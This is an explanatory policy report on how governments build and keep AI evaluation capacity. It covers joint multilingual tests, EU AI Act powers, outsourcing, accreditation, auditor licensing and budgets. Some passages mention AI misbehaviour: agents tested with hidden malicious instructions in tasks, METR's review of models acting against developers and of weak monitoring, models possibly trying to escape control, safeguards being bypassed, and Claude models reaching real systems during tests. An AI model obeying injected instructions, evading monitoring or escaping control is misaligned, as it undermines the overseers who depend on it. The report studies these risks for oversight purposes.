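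GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so Singapore's correction raised its score by about 83 questions. Without it, Singapore would have reported more than two and a half times as many mistakes. The original gap was more than six standard errors, too large to be due to chance. The published margins match one standard error for a test of this length, so the remaining 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores is about two standard errors. The teams may not have found every difference in their set-ups.

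The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams chose different prompts, not because any of them made a mistake. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt, and the model scored 82.7. The other two teams gave it basic instructions, which produced a score of 73.3. Anyone who read only the British result would have seen a margin of 0.4 points and not known that another competent team could get a score nine points higher. The teams found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompts.

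### Ten languages, then agents

For the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages to see whether their safeguards worked outside English. An AI model graded the answers, and people from the partner institutes checked the grades in the languages they knew.

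The checks caught many answers that the automatic grader had wrongly accepted. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 400 Japanese prompts, annotators rejected 81 answers from one model and 30 from the other. The automatic grader had accepted 40 of the 81 and 19 of the 30. An office with no Japanese speakers could not have noticed these errors. Across the languages, the most common reason for such disagreements was that the answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

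Some prompts also changed meaning from one country to another. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, where the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations no longer did. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though this makes scores in different languages harder to compare.

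Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests in their own computing environments. Other members had smaller roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. This criticism is fair if the aim is to build skills in every member country, because marking answers doesn't teach people how to run a test.

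Kenya did more in the third exercise, published in July 2025. It contributed ten fraud tasks and helped to analyse the hacking results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the US as a participant. Singapore again ran the main tests for the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request or carried out a harmless one without causing harm. On average, one agent passed 46% of tasks and the other 23%.

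Human checks mattered even more here, because one AI grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Canada's team also found that when the user was innocent but the task contained a hidden malicious instruction, the pass rate alone often made the agents look safer in Farsi than in English. The team thinks this was because the agents were worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

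In the other half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. Each office then varied different settings, so together they tested more settings than a single office would have had time for. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference to the success rate, and doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Both models were fairly weak, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could still lead testers to underestimate a stronger model.

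### What agreement between laboratories proves

A joint test works as a check because every laboratory gives the same questions to the same model. If their scores differ by more than chance allows, the cause must be in how they ran or scored the test. A laboratory working alone has no other scores to compare with its own. Singapore's score of 89.9%, for example, seemed plausible until the team saw the other two.

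An office can use the same check after a change of staff. The new team reruns a test that a partner has run on the same open-weight model and compares the results question by question. If the scores don't match, the partner can help find out why, even when nobody who built the test still works for either government.

However, laboratories can agree on a result that is wrong. The third exercise used Intercode, a public set of 79 hacking tasks. The instructions for one task referred to a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues blame this error for four failures in ten attempts. Another task needed a file from the internet that the agents couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Other laboratories could have repeated the tests, seen the same failures and mistaken them for weakness in the models. The testers found the problems by searching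 the transcripts.

Shared software carries the same risk. The first exercise used two testing frameworks, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and the teams had to reconcile their methods afterwards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that for the hacking tests in the second exercise, members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, which saved time in the review. If a fault in Inspect lowered the scores at every institute using it by six points, their results would still agree, and the agreement would make the wrong figure more convincing.

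Shared tests can also spread mistakes. An error in the Inspect Evals version of Cybench could have reached every participant in the third exercise through CAISI's adaptation of that version. If several governments rely on the same hidden questions, a single leak spoils the test for all of them.

An office can reduce these risks without building everything twice. It could use Inspect for its daily work and rerun five tests a year in a different framework. It could also keep a small private set of questions for each shared benchmark. A model that scores much higher on the shared questions than on private ones of equal difficulty was probably trained on the shared ones.

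### Agreements between two countries

The UK also has its own agreements alongside the Network. The agreement with the US, signed in April 2024, is the oldest of the three main ones and has produced the most. According to AISI, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and arrange staff transfers. In late 2024 they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the cooperation has continued through a change of US government.

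The agreement with Australia dates from May 25, 2026. The two countries aim to share information about AI capabilities and risks, exchange good testing practice and do joint research, according to the Australian Government (2026). The law firm Hunton (2026) expects the agreement to include staff exchanges. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, although Australian researchers had already taken part in the joint tests. A new institute can learn a lot from a staff exchange, but it will have few experienced people to send in return.

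On June 30, 2026, Germany and the UK issued a joint statement on research, testing and international standards (Government Technology, *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*). Three weeks earlier, Germany's National Security Council had formally decided to create a testing institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Germany is not a member of the Network in its own right, so the statement gives the new institute a direct link to an experienced one.

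Much of AISI's appeal as a partner comes from its early access to American models, which turned out to depend on the White House. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. AISI had just evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and shown that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

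### Seventeen days without access

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI.

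The administration then reversed its decision. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two news reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

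The American position had some logic, since a government will want to repair its own systems before a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws becomes widely available. A delay is also less restrictive than a ban. But AISI's quick round of automated tests took one to two weeks in 2024, so a 17-day delay can use up all the time for testing before release. It also means that no second laboratory can check the first one's results when a mistake in them would matter most.

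AISI kept its staff, money and software throughout. The 2024 agreement listed shared model access as an aim, but the White House could bypass it by making its request to the companies, and AISI can't compel them to share anything. An office can therefore keep its expertise and still be unable to test the most important models.

An office cut off from closed models could still use open-weight models to maintain its hacking tests and study abilities several months behind those of the leading models. AISI found in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The office would learn little about the safeguards on closed models, because each developer builds its own.

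### The EU's shared experts

The EU's AI Act provides for countries to share expertise. Article 68 requires the Commission to set up a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office, warn it of possible systemic risks and help develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models. Under Article 69, member states can call on these experts to help them enforce the Act, but may have to pay.

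The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 and may have changed these fees, so a country planning to use the panel should check the amended text. Under the Commission's original proposal, member states would have paid the same rate that the Commission pays the experts.

Article 84 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which test products for national authorities, develop new methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. A country with only two evaluators could then ask one of them to run a test that the country couldn't run itself.

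These arrangements look more complete on paper than in practice. The Commission invited applications for 60 places on the panel in June 2025, for renewable terms of 24 months. If all the members start together, their terms will end together, the same problem AISI has with its fixed-term contracts. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any testing structure under Article 84, which sets no deadline. Without such a structure, a small member state could get advice from an expert but would still need somebody to run the test.

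### Three ways to divide the work

Countries could organise the sharing in at least three ways:

| Model | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | One office runs the tests and its partners help to interpret them | Everyone loses if the hub makes a mistake or loses access |
| Division of labour | Each office maintains certain tests for the whole group | A test can disappear when its only home loses staff |
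| Mutual recognition | Each office accepts the others' results without repeating them | A wrong result spreads unless someone checks the laboratories |

Singapore acted as a hub in the language tests. This arrangement requires the fewest resources from the partners, but they learn the least from it. In the hacking half of the third exercise, the offices came closer to dividing the work, with each testing different settings.

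Mutual recognition has a good precedent in physical measurement. Since 1999, national measurement institutes, including NIST, have recognised one another's calibration certificates under an international arrangement. To support it, different laboratories regularly measure the same object and compare their results. AI offices could make similar comparisons by jointly testing an open-weight model. The nine-point gap on SQuAD2.0 suggests that they shouldn't yet accept one another's scores alone, but they could accept scores that come with the prompt, settings and logs.

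The obvious objection to keeping independent laboratories is that small states can't afford them. This is right about complete copies. At the Inspect Evals ratio of about one maintainer for every 30 tests, a suite of 80 tests needs 2.7 people. If all ten members of the Network maintained their own copy, they would need 27 people between them. But if two members looked after each test, the whole group would need only

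$$\frac{80 \times 2}{30} \approx 5.3$$

people, or about half a person per member. Coordination would add to this, and tests with secret data would cost more. Even at double the figure, a second home for every test is within reach of a small office.

The two institutions that keep copies of a test should not both need the same allied government's consent to access a model, because that government could then stop both from testing with one decision. For hacking tests, the US has both the strongest developers and its own testing centre, so a European or Asian office could hold the second copy and practise running it on open-weight models.

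An office that can't get access to a model could also send its tests to an office that has it. During those 17 days, AISI could in principle have given CAISI a set of tests to run and accepted the scores. CAISI would have seen the hidden questions, and AISI couldn't have adjusted its prompts during testing. Still, a result from CAISI would have been better than none, because the two offices have worked together since 2024 and CAISI is a trusted partner.

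## Buying tests from outside organisations

An office that can't run a test itself, and has no partner abroad that can, may pay an outside organisation to do it. Whether this still helps the office three years later depends on who holds the code, data and know-how when the funding ends.

### Five ways to pay for a test

The simplest arrangement is a contract for one piece of work. *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers benchmarking of language models in biology. Another DSIT contract, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, appears in a procurement list at £298,630. In July 2025 AISI hired a research partner to help test models' hacking skills and their ability to act on their own. AISI received 18 tenders through a government list of approved AI suppliers. It gave price a weight of 20, presumably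 out of 100, so a strong team could beat a cheaper one.

Under a framework contract, an office chooses suppliers and agrees terms once, then orders work as needed. This suits an office that may get a new model at a week's notice and can't run a competition for each test. In its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, DSIT told suppliers it was considering such a contract for AISI, with several suppliers of "Frontier AI Research Services".

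The EU AI Office issued a €9 million tender in May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of its six lots cover one type of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and socio-technical risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model each risk and set thresholds. They also build evaluation tools that stay private to the European Commission, so the Commission should still have them when the contracts end.

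FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the CBRN work for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. If all six lots run for three years, the €9 million averages €500,000 per lot per year, which might pay for three or four specialists. The expertise behind one test is spread across four organisations, so the AI Office needs someone who understands how the parts fit together.

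A long-term public research centre gives outside experts more time to build up knowledge. In the United States, a non-profit, university or company runs a federally funded research and development center for a government agency, under renewable agreements of up to five years. NIST has sponsored one for cybersecurity since 2014, run by the non-profit MITRE. Such a centre can handle sensitive government data and can pay more than the civil service, but it must stay free of conflicts of interest. The agency may come to depend on it, because no other supplier has had the same access.

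Governments can also give grants or require developers to hire licensed auditors. Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is meant to develop new testing technologies. Grants are good for inventing methods, but an office can't rely on a grant recipient to test a particular model within days.

| Form | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who usually owns the code and data | What remains when it ends |
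|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for one test | Government | Government | Depends on the contract | A report, plus the test if the contract requires it |
| Framework contract | Government | Government, from approved suppliers | One set of terms for all orders | The same, plus other suppliers who know the terms |
| Public research centre | Government | Government chooses the operator | Government usually has broad rights | A trained team, if a new operator can keep it |
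| Grant | Government | Government, from proposals | The recipient | Whatever the recipient published |
| Licensed auditor | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Auditor and developer | A report in the government's files |

Under British copyright law, a contractor owns the code it writes unless the contract transfers ownership. An office that pays for a test but forgets to include a transfer clause may have to pay again to use it.

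An office can also pay another organisation to employ experts. For the international AI safety report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, AISI (2025) sought an outside organisation to find, contract, employ and pay the technical specialists who write it. This avoids slow government hiring, but the specialists are then on the outside organisation's staff.

### Article 92 of the AI Act

A contractor also needs access to the model. Most get it from the developer, but the EU has the legal power to provide it. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks.

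The Commission may then appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate the model on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI developer. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. According to the European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, if the evaluation finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce it or to restrict the model's availability.

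The experts' access therefore doesn't depend on good relations with the developer. If an expert leaves, the Commission can appoint another and make the same demand. But Article 92 is an enforcement power with conditions, so the AI Office can't use it routinely to get access to every new model before release.

### What METR could see

METR's work on Anthropic's models is an example of outside assessment where access depends on an agreement with the developer. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risks from its own models, in a public version and a fuller internal one. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part about models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's evidence but couldn't test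 the models to check it. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples in the internal version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

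METR got much wider access for two further reports on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. As a result, the public could check less of the evidence, even though METR had seen more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

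A government that relies on such a review should get the unredacted version and the right to keep it. Otherwise the evidence stays with the developer, and the only other record is what a few evaluators remember, and they may change jobs.

### How accreditation works

An office choosing between outside testers needs some way to tell which are competent. Accreditation is formal confirmation by a recognised body that a testing organisation is competent to do stated kinds of test. For laboratories, the main international standard is ISO/IEC 17025, and the process goes roughly as follows:

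1. The laboratory chooses a scope, such as automated tests of language models on hacking tasks. Accreditation for these tests doesn't extend to, say, biology.
2. It writes down its methods, shows that they are valid, estimates their uncertainty, and keeps records of its staff's training and its results. It also has to identify threats to its impartiality.
3. It applies to a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Assessors who know the field read the records, question staff and watch them carry out a test.
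4. The laboratory corrects any faults, and the accreditation body grants the accreditation. It then returns for regular checks and a full reassessment every few years.

The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser gives several laboratories the same item to measure. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organisers. A common way to score a laboratory is

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

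where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers reasonable. A score beyond ±2 is a warning, and one beyond ±3 usually requires action.

In the Network's joint test of Llama-3.1, for example, the organiser could have taken the average of the British and American mathematics scores, 95.6, as the accepted value and set *σ* at 1.5 points. Singapore's first score of 89.9 would then have had a *z* of −3.8, so the team would have known that there was a fault to find, but not where it was. Its corrected score of 96.2 would have had a *z* of 0.4.

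Accreditation is useful for an office worried about turnover because accredited organisations have to tell the accreditation body when key personnel change. The assessors can then check whether the remaining staff can still do the test. But the assessors have to know the subject too, and in AI the accreditation body would be hiring them from the same small group of experts as everyone else.

A related kind of accreditation already exists for AI. Certification companies check whether an organisation complies with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and UKAS accredits those companies under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its first group included Schellman and TÜV UK, and 12 more organisations were going through the application process in 2025. A certificate shows that a developer has an orderly process for managing AI, but not that anyone has measured what its model can do.

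### Why Britain did not certify AI auditors at once

AI assurance means checking AI systems and showing others that they can be trusted. The UK government considered ways to certify this work in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on September 3, 2025. The options included certifying the people who do it and certifying particular processes, such as a bias audit.

Certifying people would give them a clear career path, but someone must first create the qualifications, and AI may change faster than the syllabus. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that, for these reasons, the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard. In 2024 UK AISI had similarly judged the science too new for an independent test to certify that an AI system is safe.

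That caution seems justified, because buyers would take a certificate issued too early as a sign that an auditor is competent when nobody has agreed what competence requires. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about audits of the risk that humans lose control of AI. Developers don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape control.

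The government planned to start with a consortium that would write a code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, according to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*. PwC's *AI assurance and live testing* adds that officials would also map what information auditors need access to. That access may matter as much as the auditors' qualifications.

By June 2026 the consortium had divided up its work. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, while AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, work on innovation and measurement. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Certification of testing companies was still a proposal in November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI help set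 the requirements for critical uses and UKAS certify the firms that meet them. They note that this would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

### The licensing scheme in the draft Great American AI Act

Two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a much quicker route in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which they released on June 4, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo audits.

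Under Section 112, CAISI would license independent verification organizations, and each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The organization would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether the framework deals adequately with catastrophic risks. The developer would have to hand over unredacted material but could set reasonable security rules.

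According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the auditor must report the audit's scope, the period covered, the materials and methods used, any limits on the work, and every "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it found. If a model changes greatly or shows unexpected abilities, the auditor may have to supplement an earlier report. CAISI's director could order an extra audit after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding.

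The reports would go to CAISI, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor wasn't independent, used obsolete methods or broke the rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The auditor could refer violations to the attorney general. But the developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

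The draft also protects auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls a liability shield. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since a catastrophe could cost far more than any auditor is worth. But it also means that a careless auditor risks only its licence, and only if CAISI notices the carelessness.

Compliance is easier to audit than the adequacy of the tests. If a developer promises to test every model for hacking skills before release, an auditor can look for the test results. To judge whether those tests are adequate, the auditor needs settled methods, which Cotra says are missing. A licensing body could start with compliance and keep judgments of adequacy advisory until there are settled methods to base licences on.

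As of mid-2026 nobody had formally introduced the bill, and according to Transformer, a provision overriding state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. States are trying parts of the idea. The Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires outside audits but doesn't license the auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a licensing scheme.

### Whether a government can judge what it buys

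The main objection to outsourcing is that a government that does none of its own testing soon can't tell a good test from a bad one. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known evidence for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. An FAA office of about 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

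The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't know. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

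This is very close to what the objection predicts, but it isn't an argument against all delegation. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that private people and organisations already did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work, at a time when flying in the United States was very safe. The FAA failed when it delegated so much that it no longer understood a critical part. But it still had inspectors and could take some work back. From 2019 it issued the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft itself, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, but only in alternating weeks.

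An outside AI auditor would be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf. But the FAA can hold a manufacturer to detailed safety standards, which AI testing lacks. A government therefore needs more judgment of its own to buy AI tests than to delegate aircraft checks.

Advocates of outsourcing seem to accept this. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have CAISI continue evaluating AI systems and let it pay critical technical experts more than normal federal rates. According to Roll Call, the draft would authorise $100 million a year (more than six times CAISI's current funding) plus licence fees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support private testers but warn against overstretching its technical staff. They say an in-house team must still write requirements, evaluate some systems itself, choose or license testers, and recognise when a method is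 obsolete, but they don't say how large the team should be.

A small team could do those jobs. Suppose an office covers four fields: hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and safeguards. With two experts in each field, two engineers to run the delivered tests and one person to manage contracts, it needs 11 people. If 30% of staff leave each year and are not replaced, there is a 70% chance that at least one field loses both experts within two years ($1 - 0.74^4$). With three experts per field, the team grows to 15 and the chance of a field losing all its experts falls to about 43%. Fifteen people would be less than a sixth of AISI's technical staff, but the office would still need to replace leavers promptly.

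The team also needs practice, which it could get by rerunning one delivered test a year without the supplier's help and comparing its scores with the supplier's. An office that can't do this has probably lost the ability to judge the other tests it buys.

### Conflicts of interest and dependence on developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had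 lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

METR's evaluators have publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which partly answers doubts about their independence. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But when a developer can veto a review, outsiders can't be sure they would have seen a harsher one. The later right to disclose redactions is therefore an improvement, even though the redacted evidence stays secret.

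Anthropic now requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and sets conditions on financial and operational dependence, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It has also begun working with SecureBio and Accenture, so METR isn't its only outside evaluator. Six METR employees have workspace, equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, though the company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These measures don't address Gyges' point about revocable access, a problem that only a law or a binding contract can fix.

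When the developer pays the auditor, a different problem arises, because the developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

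Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so rechecking an AI audit would cost more than rechecking a pollution audit. Still, the experiment suggests a simple change to the American draft. CAISI could collect the audit fees and assign a licensed auditor to each developer, so that developers pay for their audits but don't choose their auditors.

### Contract terms that keep the knowledge

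A government can protect itself against losing a supplier by writing a few duties into the contract:

- The supplier deposits its code, prompts, software versions and scoring rubrics in a repository that the office controls, at every milestone.
- The supplier delivers the result of every attempt at every question, with the full transcripts. It deletes its own copies of hidden questions when the contract ends.
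- Two named people at the supplier know each test. The supplier reports within a week if either leaves, and answers questions for six months after the contract ends.
- The office may give all this material to another supplier.

The office should hold back part of the price until it has confirmed that these terms work. On a £300,000 contract, it might keep £45,000 until one of its own staff has rerun the test from the deposited files and got a score within the expected range. This gives the supplier a strong reason to find anything it left out.

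Some suppliers will refuse to give up ownership because they sell the same test to others. The office can let them keep ownership in exchange for a permanent right to use and change the test and to pass it to other contractors. If a supplier won't hand over its code, a third party can hold a copy and release it should the supplier close or drop the test. Inspect Evals could move to a new maintainer partly because its code was already public.

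A second supplier is the most expensive safeguard. Suppose it costs £30,000 for another firm to learn the test and repeat a tenth of it, and rebuilding the test from nothing would cost £200,000. If the second firm could take over at no further cost, the arrangement would save money on average when the chance of losing the first supplier is above 15%. A second firm could also catch mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during tests that the same outside partner had built and wrongly connected to the internet. A second firm setting up the same tests independently might have noticed the connection.

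## Money, legal authority and independence

Good contracts and handover files keep a test usable, but an office also needs money to run it, access to the model and the freedom to report what it finds. It can lose any of these even if all its evaluators stay.

### The American centre's budget

The published figures for the American centre's budget differ mostly because they count different sources of money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies.

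AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times", and 8.9 times $10 million. ABC News's eight-to-one ratio therefore leaves out the loan and probably uses a slightly lower figure for AISI. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, so it has up to twice as much money per person to spend on things like computing and outside contractors.

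The loan makes the American centre look better funded than it is. When the loan runs out, the centre's budget will fall to $10 million, a third less than in 2026. Agencies normally have to repay at least part of such a loan. If the centre had to repay all of it over five years from a $10 million annual budget, it would have $8 million a year left, little more than half its 2026 budget. In June 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment on funding and the reimbursement of loans but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee.

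### Annual budgets and long test programmes

Congress sets the centre's budget one year at a time, and often late. If it hasn't passed a budget by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, it usually passes a stopgap that funds agencies at the previous year's rate but doesn't let them start new projects. If it passes neither, much of the government's work stops, as it did for 43 days in autumn 2025.

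Much of a testing office's work takes longer than a year, so it depends on budgets that Congress hasn't passed yet. Examples are a two-year contract for an evaluator, three rounds of tests on hidden data and a panel of old models for linking scores. If each new budget has a 90% chance of renewing a programme, a programme that needs two renewals has an 81% chance of reaching its third year, and one that needs four has a 66% chance of reaching its fifth. A cautious manager will prefer work that produces results within the year, such as a report on a new model, to maintaining an old test for a comparison in 2029.

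The British and European offices can plan further ahead. UK spending reviews set ministries' budgets for several years, although Parliament still approves the money annually and ministers can move it from AISI to something else. The EU sets seven-year spending ceilings, which make it easier to sign contracts like the AI Office's three-year one for chemical and biological risks. The current ceilings end in 2027.

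A long programme can survive on annual budgets, however. NIST's TREC search tests have since 1992, but they cost only about $2 million a year. A government that won't promise its testing office five years of funding could still protect funding for the small team that keeps old tests running. A suite of 80 tests would need about three people, at perhaps $1 million a year before computing costs.

### Voluntary access and legal powers

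The Trump administration has chosen to keep the centre's access to closed models voluntary. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. AISI also depends on developers' consent, which is why a White House request could interrupt its access in September 2026.

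The US government has some power over AI models, but its testing centre does not. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The centre belongs to the same department and seems to have tested the model a few days earlier. Nobody in the government was legally obliged to consider the centre's results, and Transformer found that they had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

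The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers make good records more important. A developer can challenge a fine in court, and its lawyers may question the test's prompts, settings and margin of error years later, after the people who ran it have left. Developers may also be less candid with an office that can fine them. An engineer who would tell AISI over the phone about a weakness they only partly understand might send the AI Office only what the law requires.

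Britain may move part of the way toward the European model. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI, including independent verification. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", would check how developers manage risks. For now the proposal is a starting point for talks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and it gives AISI no new right of access.

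### Article 70 and the national authorities

The AI Office deals with general-purpose models, while national authorities in the 27 member states check most other AI systems. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to staff these authorities.

Each country must name at least one authority that approves the bodies assessing high-risk systems, and at least one that checks products on the market. It must give them adequate money, equipment and people, including "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available". Together, the staff need an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Countries must review these needs every year. Every two years, they must also report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff and whether these are adequate. The first report was due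 on August 2, 2025, and the next is due in August 2027.

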